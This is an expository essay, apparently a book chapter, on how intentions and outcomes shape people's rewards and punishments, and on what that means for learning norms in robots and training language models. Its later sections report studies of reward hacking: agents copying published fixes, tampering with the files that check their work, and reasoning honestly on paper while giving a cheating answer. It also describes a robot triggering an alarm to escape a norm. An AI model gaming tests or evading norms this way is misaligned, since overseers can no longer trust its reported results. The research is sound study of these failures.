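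Later experiments avoided these problems. Theo Offerman found that people were 67 per cent more likely to reduce someone's payoff when that person had chosen to make a low offer than when a computer had made it. In another experiment, player A could give player B up to 6 units of money, which the experimenter tripled, or take up to 6 units away. B could then send a reward, or pay to destroy A's money, with each unit spent destroying three. B spent significantly more on destroying A's money when A had chosen to take than when a random device had made that decision, but some players punished A even when the decision was random.

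In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber, Wang and Costa, 2009), one player divided 10 dollars by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die usually gave a selfish division, another a fair one and the third a generous one, but any die could give any of the three. The second player, who knew which die the first had chosen and how it had landed, could then add to or subtract from the first player's money. Both the choice and the roll affected the response, but the roll mattered considerably more.

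Intentions also depend on knowledge. In an experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser, players divided 100 chips. Each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so splitting the money equally meant giving the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal splits of the money much more often if they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value.

People may also reject an unfair offer to make the payoffs more equal, and one experiment removed this motive. If the responder rejected an 8/2 offer, each player lost 2 points, leaving the proposer with 6 and the responder with 0. The gap stayed at 6, so under inequity aversion rejecting was worth −6α and accepting was worth 2 − 6α, and every responder should have accepted. Yet 19 per cent rejected the offer, compared with 56 per cent when a rejection left both players with nothing. Roughly a third of the ordinary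 rejections may therefore reflect a wish to punish rather than to equalise payoffs.

### Weaker evidence for rewarding good intentions

People seem to respond to intentions less consistently when they reward than when they punish. In an experiment by Gary Charness, an employer offered a wage and a worker then chose how much effort to make. Higher wages led to more effort even when a random device, rather than the employer, had set them. Workers made slightly less effort for a low wage if the employer had chosen it, apparently to punish stinginess. They made the same effort for a high wage whether or not the employer had chosen it, so they didn't seem to give any extra reward for deliberate generosity.

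James Cox found that people returned about a third more to someone who had trusted them with money than they gave when the experimenter had assigned them the same sums. In an experiment by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, however, people rewarded a kind choice no more than they rewarded the same result when the other player had no choice.

Two experiments found larger effects. In the game of giving and taking, B sent back significantly more if A had chosen to give. In a study by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, two-thirds of players responded kindly to a kind decision, but only a third did when the first player had no alternative. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that, for kind behaviour, concern for equality and the total payoff matters more than intentions. If trainers behave like these players, their praise may reveal more about results than their criticism does, and less about how they judge the learner's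 aims.

### The same payoffs in different words

In other games too, an option that people rarely choose can change what they do. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by John List in which one person had 10 dollars and another had 5. The person with 10 dollars could give the other up to 5, and about 70 per cent gave something, often 2.50. When List added the option of taking one dollar from the other person, the most common choice became giving nothing, although only 20 per cent took the dollar. Some people seem to have given in the original game because giving nothing was the meanest option they had.

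The wording used to describe an act can also affect people's choices when its consequences do not change. Responders in an ultimatum game are more likely to turn down an offer if the button is labeled "rejecting the proposer's offer" than "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another game, one person chooses between equal payoffs for three people and a larger total split unequally. People choose the equal payoffs more often when the instructions label them "more fair", and the larger total more often when the instructions label it "more generous".

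Capraro and colleagues conclude that utility should depend on how people describe an action as well as on what it produces. A follow-up, *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), reports that researchers have replicated effects of language many times in different settings. In one experiment it describes, people who were about to receive money from someone else could choose the instructions the giver would read. A significant share chose the wording likely to earn them more.

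Capraro and colleagues list four studies that did not replicate one such effect, the greater generosity that Krupka and Weber found in the taking version of the dictator game.

Words may affect choices by showing people which norm applies. The effect of the two labels in the ultimatum experiment depended on what participants thought was morally right. If this explanation is correct, a model that included people's beliefs about the norm, as Krupka and Weber's does, might not need the words as a separate input.

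### Wrongness, blame and punishment

The wording of a question can also change how much people's judgements depend on intentions. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, describes two men who drive home drunk in the snow and lose control of their cars. One hits a tree and the other kills a girl. In Massachusetts, the first could expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison. The men seem to have behaved equally wrongly, but treating them the same would also seem strange.

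Cushman tested this with eight short stories, each of which he varied in three ways. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal while her partner holds it. She may or may not want to burn her partner's hand, may or may not believe that the heat will reach it, and either burns it or doesn't because her partner happens to let go. This gives eight versions of each story. Cushman asked each of four groups of 160 people a different question: how wrong the act was, whether it was permissible, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment.

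The table shows how much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained within a story. Interactions between the factors and unexplained variation make up the rest.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

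The outcome hardly affected judgements of wrongness but explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. These percentages also depend on the stories, and might be different if the harm were death instead of burned hands. But every group read the same stories, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the exact figures.

Belief mattered more than desire for every question, which Cushman finds intuitive. Serving a guest a cake you believe is poisonous is wrong even if you do not want to hurt anyone, while merely hoping that an ordinary cake is poisonous is not. "Reward for intentions" could therefore mean reward for what someone believed would happen, what they wanted to happen, or both.

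In a further experiment, the partner's hand always burned, either because of Jenny or because her partner let go in time and then picked up a different piece of hot metal. Whether Jenny was the cause explained 6 per cent of the variation in judgements of wrongness, 36 per cent in punishment and 56 per cent in blame. If Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, people blamed and punished her less when the other piece of metal burned the hand than when nothing did.

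This is odd, since her attempt was the same and the partner ended up worse off. Cushman explains it with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an act and consider what the person believed and wanted. When another piece of metal causes the burn, the first process leads people to judge Jenny more leniently because she did not cause it. When nobody is hurt, there is no harm to trace, so people judge her mainly by her bad intention.

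### How far the pattern extends

Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review later research and describe the same division, in which people judge wrongness mainly by mental states, while different kinds of judgement weigh mental states and outcomes differently. They add that people also infer from an outcome what someone must have been thinking. A trainer who sees a robot break a bowl may therefore conclude that it was careless, even if she would have called the same movements careful had the bowl survived. Asking her to judge only the intention would not completely remove the outcome's influence.

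How people weigh intentions and outcomes also changes with age and with the kind of act. Between the ages of 4 and 8, children increasingly judge people by what they intended instead of what they caused (Cushman, Sheketoff et al., 2013). Young and Saxe (2011) found that intent counted for less in judgements of taboo acts such as incest than in judgements of harm.

Cushman's participants were visitors to an English-language website, and other communities may judge differently. Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*. People in all ten took intentions and mitigating circumstances into account, but to greatly varying degrees. A robot trained by people from one of these societies might therefore learn to weigh intentions and outcomes differently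 from a robot trained by people from another, even if the trainers agreed about which outcomes were good.

### What a trainer's score measures

These findings matter for any system that learns from people's scores, including language models. Suppose a robot offers to carry soup for diners whose hands are full, and spills one bowl in ten. A trainer gives it 1 point for each attempt to help and subtracts 10k points for each spill, where k is the weight she puts on the outcome. The robot averages 1 − k points per trip, compared with 0 for standing still.

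If the trainer is answering the question "Did it do anything wrong?", k might be 0.2. Helping would then average 0.8 points, and the robot would learn to help. If she is answering "How much should we punish it?", k might be 1.5, even though her opinion of the robot is the same. Helping would then average −0.5 points, and the robot would learn to stand still. More trips would average out the luck of individual spills, but they would not show which k the designer should want.

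A designer could measure k by showing trainers the same attempt with and without a spill. The difference between the two scores is 10k. The designer could also ask trainers for a score before they see the result, so that they couldn't reason backwards from it. But a spill can be evidence that the robot was moving too fast, and a trainer who never saw the results might not realise how risky its movements were. Keeping the scores from before and after trainers see the result separate would let the designer use both and decide openly how to combine them.

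Another problem with treating scores as rewards is that trainers may not intend a learner to add them up. Ho, Cushman, Littman and Austerweil (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two ways of teaching. A trainer could choose rewards so that a learner that maximises their total ends up behaving correctly. Or she could use each reward to tell the learner whether its last action was right, provided the learner knows she is teaching it. Across several experiments, people strongly favoured the second.

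A standard reinforcement learner that takes such comments literally can learn to do the wrong thing. Suppose the tray rack is two steps away, and a trainer gives a robot 1 point for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step back. The lesson ends when the robot reaches the rack. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight there is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Stepping forward and back forever is worth

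(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) = 2.89,

so the robot never delivers the tray. It resembles the assistant that kept the diner in the soup queue, because it too collects a reward for progress without finishing.

The trainer could prevent this by deducting more than about 0.71 points for each step back. But she would have to calculate the value of every possible loop, and people who mean their scores as comments have no reason to do that. A learner that treated the scores as comments would walk straight to the rack, since the trainer approved of every step forward and disapproved of every step back.

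Even this learner could draw the wrong lesson from an accident. If it took a correct step but tripped and got −1 for the broken bowls, it might conclude that it should have gone the other way.

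## Agents taught norms directly by people

A reward of −1 after a robot trips with a tray doesn't identify which part of its behaviour was wrong, but a person could tell the robot directly. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers first identify a community's norms by experiment and store them in the robot as a starting list. People from the community would then correct the list in a "norm-learning game", in which the robot proposes a plan for a situation and they point out its mistakes.

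### Collecting a community's norms

Malle and colleagues tried out the first step in two studies. In one, 80 people recruited online each saw pictures of four places, out of a set of eight that included a library, a beach and a restaurant. They had up to a minute per picture to type a list of actions. Some participants listed what one is "supposed to do here" and others what one is "not allowed to do here". On average, they listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per place, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

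On average, 77 per cent of participants wrote down a place's most common prescription, but fewer than 20 per cent wrote down the tenth most common. Prescriptions were also highly specific to particular places. The researchers listed the ten most common for each, and 70 of these 80 appeared on only one list, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions.

The other study asked 100 people to recognise norms instead of recalling them. For each of four places, they judged 14 actions, seven from that place's list and seven from the lists for other places. Over 90 per cent recognised the place's own prescriptions, and about half also accepted those from elsewhere. People therefore agree on many more norms than they can list in a minute. They distinguished less between places when judging prohibitions, with acceptance rates between 70 and 82 per cent whether or not the prohibition came from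 that place's list. This may be partly because many actions forbidden in a library are also forbidden in a restaurant.

Neither study measured every part of Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm. One action that participants listed was putting on sunscreen, which is good advice at a beach but hardly something that strangers demand of one another. Malle and colleagues also measure a norm's prevalence by the share of people who recognise it, although they define prevalence as how far people comply. They report that people largely agree on how to rank words such as "suggested", "required" and "forbidden" by strength, so a later questionnaire could use such words to measure deontic force. Asking "Would you object if someone didn't?" would test for a demand more directly.

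### Efficiency as one norm among others

Malle and colleagues picture the robot's list of norms as a cube whose three dimensions are contexts, actions and deontic force (whether an action is required, permitted or forbidden). A slice through the cube contains the norms for one context, and most actions have no norm in that context. The cube represents exceptions as narrower contexts. For example, a nurse's robot might start with "be quiet in a patient's room" and later learn to answer when the patient asks a question.

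Each entry assigns value to an action regardless of what the action leads to. Malle and colleagues argue that this helps a robot that cannot predict results. Such a robot could announce itself before entering a room without a model of what this achieves, relying on the community's norms to lead to acceptable outcomes. One could instead reward the robot for keeping patients calm, which announcements help to do, but they answer that it would then have to estimate patients' states of mind, which following the norm does not require. This practical argument is sensible, but a robot without a model of what an announcement is for might wake a sleeping patient with one, until somebody added that exception to its list.

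The robot also has to weigh norms against its task. Designers usually do this by adding points for good conduct to the reward. Malle and colleagues object that a designer can measure the time or energy a robot saves, whereas the value of complying with a norm is often symbolic and can change in new situations. They therefore turn the task's demands into norms, so that both can be compared by their deontic force. The robot then looks for the plan whose violations carry the least total deontic force.

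Suppose a robot carrying trays can either push through a queue, which breaks a prohibition with a force of −0.6, or go round it, which breaks the norm "Be efficient", with a force of 0.3. It goes round because that breaks the weaker norm. If people in the hall disagree, they only need to tell it which breach is worse, and it can adjust the two forces. This is easier than deciding how many points to deduct for each breach.

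However, Malle and colleagues do not specify how to combine the penalties for several breaches. If penalties are summed and each wasted step adds 0.3, four wasted steps total 1.2, more than a single breach of the strongest possible prohibition. The designer would have to decide whether "Be efficient" applies to each step or to the whole journey, and that decision could matter more than the forces people taught the robot.

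The robot receives a penalty for violating a norm but no reward for complying. Malle and colleagues point out that if compliance were rewarded, the robot could collect endless rewards for all the prohibitions it was not breaking, such as those against the countless ways to crash into things. Suppose it got 1 for every step without a violation and 3 more for delivering a tray five steps away, which would end the task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, delivering the tray would be worth about 6.1, while wandering harmlessly forever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Penalizing only violations removes this incentive to wander. However, it also gives a robot that cannot avoid small violations a reason to give up early, so the prescriptions that keep it working must be strong enough to prevent that.

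### Corrections that name the mistake

In the norm-learning game, a teacher might tell the robot that it is at a hospital's front desk and has to take medication to a patient. The robot proposes its actions, and the teacher can correct three kinds of mistake. The robot may have misjudged the context, in which case the teacher tells it where it is. It may lack a norm, such as asking the chief physician for permission before picking up pain medication. Or it may know the right norms but give them the wrong priority, for example by going through an open door when announcing itself matters more.

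A single score would merge all three. The game also lets a robot propose forbidden actions safely, which is useful because a robot in a law-abiding community would rarely see people break prohibitions. With enough teachers, the robot could compare their corrections and ask about inconsistencies, which would help it separate one teacher's quirk from a norm.

Malle and colleagues had not yet run the game and wrote that "a full test of this model is yet to come". Their data therefore support only the first step of the method.

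Later evidence suggests that telling an agent a norm works much better than leaving the agent to infer it. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in simulated communities, each with one hidden and arbitrary norm, such as queueing in a zigzag. For 200 steps, a model could watch the others and see a red mark on anyone who broke the norm, itself included. It then had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, 55.3 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7 per cent. The models learned mainly from being marked themselves, less from seeing others marked, and hardly at all from watching others comply.

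Enforcement is rarely as visible or prompt outside a simulation, so agents there may benefit even more from being told the norm. But someone has to know the norm and put it into words, which was easy for the researchers because they had invented it.

A robot can also learn norms by asking people about them. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, took a Pepper robot through several indoor places, where it learned to recognise each scene and asked a human partner about the norms there. This addresses both missing norms and mistakes about context. But with only one partner, the robot could record that person's preferences as the norms of the place.

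### Norms folded back into a reward

Members of the same team went back to a reward function when they built a learning program, described in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). They simulated a robot that had to reach a goal on a grid of 5 by 10 coloured cells while avoiding prohibited areas. The robot learned a reward for each of five colours. At each step, its teachers, which were also programs, either told it the right action or scored the action it had just taken. When told the right action, the robot adjusted its rewards to make that action more likely.

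The researchers averaged their results over 50 runs. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more scoring tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70 per cent instruction and 30 per cent scoring seemed the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

The kind of score teachers gave mattered more. Some teachers scored the long-term consequences of the robot's current policy, but the robot treated each score as a rating of its last action. In that case, robots that gave weight to the future reached the goal but committed many violations, while short-sighted robots committed few violations but hardly ever reached the goal. When teachers scored only the last action and assumed that the robot would behave perfectly afterwards, the far-sighted robots did well at both reaching the goal and avoiding violations.

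*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) also represents the norms of a context as a reward function. It reports that a simulated robot learned faster when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of how to cross each one. It also reports that people naturally use both instruction and evaluation, and choose between them based on how expert the robot seems and how well it is learning. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) studies these choices in people teaching a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting.

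These programs combine two ways of teaching, but they still learn rewards that mix norms with the teacher's own preferences. Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that people often disagree about norms, and leave that disagreement for later work.

Another approach is to learn the norms separately and then combine them with the task. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used a program that classifies descriptions of behaviour as normative or not. It had learned to do this from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does. The classifier was up to 90 per cent accurate on the comic, but it transferred poorly to the text-based games in which the agents acted. These are its average scores for four actions there:

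| Action | Score for "normative" | Score for "non-normative" |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

By these scores, making fun of people is more acceptable than walking south.

Two of the agents multiplied their task reward by the classifier's output. In a game about a bank robbery, an agent with only the task reward learned the shortest solution, which was to beat an informant and shoot the robbers. The two agents almost always took a longer, peaceful route. But with one of three sets of action descriptions written by online workers, one of the two mixed peaceful and violent actions.

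In another game, a post office clerk earned rewards for stamping forms and lost the chance of one whenever it helped somebody. Neither of the two agents helped much. The multiplication would explain this, because helping earned no task reward, and zero times any verdict is zero. A third agent kept the reward unchanged and instead multiplied its preference for each action by the verdict just before choosing. It helped far more often and earned about 40 per cent of the highest task score. But preferences can be negative, and a negative preference times a negative verdict is positive, so a negative verdict from the classifier can make an action with a negative preference more likely.

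### The price of a broken norm

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, divide norms into mandatory rules and social norms. If the agent chooses an action that breaks a mandatory rule, such as a speed limit, the system carries out the nearest permitted action instead. Social norms, which a program learns from recorded behaviour, affect the agent's "reputation" w, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the agent departs from the norms and recovers as it complies. The agent receives w × r instead of a positive reward r, and (2 − w) × r instead of a negative one.

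In a small example, an agent loses 1 per step and gets 100 at its goal, and there is a social norm against walking on the lawn. The table shows the value of three routes for different numbers of good steps needed to restore a ruined reputation.

| Steps to recover | Worst route across the lawn | Milder trespass | Round the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

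If the agent can recover in four steps, it should take the worst route, because its reputation is restored just in time for the reward of 100. If recovery takes nine steps, it should go round. The agent can therefore break the social norm by giving up some reward, losing little if it trespasses early and nearly everything if it trespasses just before the goal. It cannot break the mandatory rules for any reward, because they block the action.

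Varys and colleagues also tested a simulated car at a busy junction. It learned from the behaviour of simulated drivers, who took between 217 and 225 time steps to cross. With only the mandatory rules, the car accelerated aggressively and took about 150 steps. With only the learned norms, it took about 160 because it crossed without giving way. With both, and a slow recovery of reputation, it averaged 225.

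This is good evidence for treating some norms as more serious than others, but the social norms the car learned were just the range of speeds that drivers usually chose, for whatever reason. The method separates rules from customs but doesn't separate norms from preferences.

### Norms that come before the reward

Norms can restrict which actions an agent may choose instead of reducing its reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on an agent that learns the expected total reward and expected total violations for each action. The agent first discards every action whose expected violations exceed a limit. If no actions remain, it keeps those with the fewest expected violations. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward from those it has kept.

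Suppose pushing through the queue earns the tray robot 10 and counts as one violation, while going round earns 6 and breaks no norm. If the designer subtracts 3 per violation from the reward, the robot pushes through, since 7 is more than 6. Subtracting 5 makes it go round, but only until pushing through earns more than 11. With a limit of zero violations, the two-stage robot goes round however much pushing through earns. Skalse and Abate proved that no single Markov reward can express this strict priority except in trivial cases.

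The norm signal can therefore stay separate until the robot chooses an action. However, the robot might then make an enormous detour to avoid one trivial violation. Counting violations also treats jumping a queue and blocking a fire exit as equally bad. Weighting each violation by its deontic force would fix that, but it would again require a common scale, this time for comparing norms with one another.

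Scheutz and Little also keep norms out of the reward. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, they have an agent learn from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory in certain states, then force it to take them. The agent learns faster because it has less to explore. However, an expert may always do something out of habit, and the agent could mistake that habit for an obligation.

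In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) has a teacher give the agent reasons. An agent delivering a package over a narrow bridge may find someone in its way or someone drowning below. If it ignores the drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that a person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent stores this as a rule. If rescuing that person would mean pushing someone else off the bridge, the judge can tell it which duty comes first. Such feedback applies to any situation with the same morally relevant facts, unlike a score for one delivery. In the prototype, however, the judge was a rule-following program, so the experiments do not show how well people could teach the agent.

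### Whose norms, and who settles conflicts

To learn the norms of a particular hospital, Malle and colleagues would also consult nursing manuals and interview people there, because the online workers who judged pictures of a library or a beach were not its staff or patients. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that their classifier reflects Western norms, and that some of these may no longer hold. Its source also presents a single idea of good behaviour, so the classifier cannot represent disagreement between communities.

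In Alcaraz's system, software "avatars" represent parties such as the user, the law and the manufacturer, and argue about whether a norm applies in the present situation. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other arguments that stand defeat its attackers. For example, a speed limit might apply unless an avatar argues that there is an emergency and no other avatar can rebut this. If the arguments don't settle a dilemma, the advisory system that Alcaraz builds on combines the parties' norms. It applies rules about whose view prevails only as a last resort.

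Somebody has to write the avatars' arguments, and a manufacturer may not want to reveal its arguments. To reduce the work, Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts exceptions to norms from records of behaviour. The algorithm must be given the norms beforehand, so it does not solve the problem of telling norms apart from preferences.

Keeping the parties separate preserves some information that a reward function loses. If one avatar represented the diner's aunt and another the food hall, both might argue for racking the tray. The system could trace each argument to its source. If the aunt changed her mind, it could drop her argument and keep the hall's.

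### Plans, attempts and motives

The norm cube has entries for contexts, actions and force, but none for intentions. The norm-learning game comes closer to capturing intentions, because teachers judge the robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The outcome therefore cannot influence their judgment, as it could when trainers scored a robot that had already spilled the soup.

HAVA goes further by lowering the agent's reputation according to the action the agent chose, even if the program replaced that action with a safe one. A car that tries to break the speed limit therefore loses reputation even though the program stops it from speeding. But the penalty does not depend on why the car chose that speed, just as the game does not account for why the robot chose its plan.

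Motives become harder to ignore when norms have exceptions, because an agent can bring about the exception to escape the norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Suppose the tray robot is allowed to abandon its trays during a fire alarm, and it learns to set off the alarm. Abandoning the trays then doesn't violate the norm, so neither penalizing violations nor limiting them will stop the robot, unless another norm forbids setting off the alarm.

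Forbidding every action that triggers an exception would go too far. In some of Alcaraz's test cases, the agent has a second, separate goal that it cannot reach without suspending the norm that blocks its first. A robot might set off the alarm because it has found a fire, or so that it can abandon its trays, and counting violations does not distinguish the two cases. The test of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed could distinguish them. If the robot no longer set off the alarm once it learned that it was already free to abandon its trays, it had been doing so to escape the norm.

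## Evidence from training language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from rewards on a far larger scale than the agents in these simulations. Developers first train them to predict text, then adjust them with rewards. Some rewards come from people's choices between replies, which can reflect taste, a shared rule or both. Others come from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, and these give the same reward regardless of the model's intentions.

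### From many people's choices to one score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two replies to the same request and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, a developer fits a reward model, which is a second program that takes a request and a reply and produces a score. The usual assumption is that raters pick reply a over reply b with probability

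e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score. This is the logistic formula of the tray model again, applied to the difference between two scores. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score well.

Suppose a food hall wants a program that reminds diners to return their trays. Raters compare a joke that insults the diner, a gentle joke and a plain request. Sixty per cent of the raters enjoy sharp humour and 40 per cent like plain speech. All of them accept a rule that staff do not insult customers, which lowers the value each rater gives the insulting joke by 2.

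| Reminder | Liking, sharp-humour raters | Liking, plain-speech raters | Effect of the rule | Totals for the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting joke | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 and −2 |
| Gentle joke | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Plain request | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 and 3 |

If each rater always picks the reminder with the higher total, the insult beats each of the other two reminders in 60 per cent of comparisons, and the gentle joke beats the plain request in 60 per cent. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for the insult, 0 for the gentle joke and −0.27 for the plain request. The program therefore learns to insult people, even though every rater accepts the rule against insults.

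Every rater would have made the same choices without the rule, so the data contain no evidence of it. If the rule subtracted 4 instead of 2, the sharp-humour raters would rank the gentle joke first, and the insult would get the lowest score of the three. But the same scores would result if there were no rule and those raters found the insult less funny.

### What pooling the choices does

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explained how a reward model combines choices that depend on "hidden context". This term covers anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the model, such as who the rater is. They proved that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen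 pairs.

The Borda counts of the three reminders are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the insult wins. If we averaged the raters' totals instead, the gentle joke would win with 1.6, ahead of the plain request with 1.2 and the insult with 1.0. A Borda count measures how many people prefer a reply, not how strongly they prefer it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

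Borda counts can also reward dishonest answers. Suppose the plain-speech raters pretend to prefer the gentle joke to the plain request. The gentle joke's count rises to 0.7 and beats the insult, so those raters get their second choice instead of their last. The developer would then have a reward model fitted to strategic answers as if they were the raters' real preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each reply, instead of a single score, to detect hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which raters sometimes chose the more helpful and honest reply and sometimes the reply that better avoided assisting with harmful requests. They did not tell their program which criterion applied to each comparison, but it still identified replies on which the two criteria conflicted. Judging replies by the low end of the range made the reward model much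 less likely to favour harmful replies to "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to get round a chatbot's safety training.

This method detects disagreement, which is not quite what we need. Raters score the insulting joke differently because their tastes differ. The rule lowers the joke's value equally for everyone, so it doesn't widen the spread of scores. A norm that everyone accepts would therefore be the hardest to find with this method, and a disputed norm would look like a difference in taste.

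Asking a different question would help more. If the food hall asked its raters which reminders most people would find acceptable from staff, all of them could reject the insult, including those who had laughed at it. Krupka and Weber's raters answered a similar question about dividing money. The dataset's developers partly did the same by asking about helpfulness and harm separately, but a reward model fitted to all the answers together has no information about which question each one answered.

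A developer can instead keep such context as an input. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on answers to political questions, each written from one of four slanted viewpoints and labelled with that viewpoint. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED". It scored 64.8 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 49.8 per cent when trained without labels and 49.4 per cent when trained with shuffled labels. The original model had scored 82.0 per cent, so correct labels prevented just under half of the drop caused by the slanted answers. The scores came from an AI judge closely related to the model that wrote those answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

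Labels of this kind could also record whether a rater was reporting a personal preference or a social norm, though they would not solve the problem of raters who do not know which one they are reporting.

### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than target pooled preferences. They argue that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

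Much like Malle and colleagues, they object that current methods conflate "norm-specific judgments with all-things-considered preferences", as the ratings of the three reminders did. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and between situations, so past choices are a poor target for an assistant with a wide range of tasks. Finally, adding up what people want may not show what they would find acceptable.

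The food hall's standard for staff would rule out the insulting joke, no matter how many raters enjoyed it. A comedy club could set a different standard for its own program, and neither venue would need to find out what humanity as a whole thinks of insults.

A defender of RLHF can reasonably object that developers still need a way to teach the model the standard. They would probably ask raters whether each reply meets it, and the raters would disagree about hard cases. Pooling their answers would bring back the Borda count and the incentive to answer tactically. The people negotiating the standard would also argue partly from their own preferences.

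This reply shows that a developer who uses standards for roles still has to combine opinions, but not that the choice of opinions is irrelevant. Sixty per cent of raters enjoying an insult is weak evidence about how staff should behave, while 60 per cent judging it acceptable would be directly relevant. The proposal's main weakness is the practical difficulty of specifying who has a stake and what happens if they cannot agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one thesis.

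### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Many of the rewards used to train language models do not involve raters. In mathematics and programming, a developer can check the final answer automatically and reward the model if it passes. Such result-based rewards are easy to compute, but they are prone to reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designer did not intend. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes coding agents that were supposed to repair software from a bug report. Some of them found a published fix and used that instead. Their code could pass the tests, so the reward did not show whether an agent had worked out the repair.

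In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how such behaviour can get into training. In their task, a model can earn the reward either by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the files that define and check it. They collected about 16,000 attempts by a stronger model and kept those that passed the check. Of these, about 1.2 per cent, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

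When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then trained the others briefly on the filtered attempts before reinforcement learning. Two of these models cheated in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at their peak, although another of similar size never learned to cheat. The filter had checked only the results of the attempts, which did not distinguish cheating from honest work.

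A step-based reward scores the work as well as the answer. It can catch a model that makes two mistakes in adding up a bill but reaches the right total because they cancel out. However, somebody has to judge every step, and rewarding steps risks making the means more attractive than the end, as Marklund and colleagues described.

The written steps may also differ from the process that produced the answer. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained several language models on coding tasks deliberately designed to allow cheating. In a number of runs, the model attempted a proper solution in its written reasoning, then gave an answer that cheated. A grader who rewarded good reasoning would have given credit for those steps.

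### Correct answers and bad reasons

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports an experiment that casts doubt on whether a perfect check would be enough to stop cheating. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, so that only an answer that made a special exception could pass them all. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28 per cent of its answers.

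They kept only honest answers, which they checked with another language model and partly by hand, and trained GPT-4o-mini on these 146 examples. The model cheated less on new problems when the training examples included the instruction to cheat, but more when they removed the instruction and kept the same honest answers.

The likely reason is that the training strengthened the habit of thinking about how to satisfy the tests. The final answer was right in every example, but the reasoning before it mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and pointed out in 20 per cent that one of them was wrong. In some, the model considered working around the wrong test before deciding to solve the problem properly.

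Another possible explanation is "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even when the text seems unrelated to that trait. To test this, the researchers trained other models on the same answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But in every model, removing the instruction left more cheating than keeping it, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

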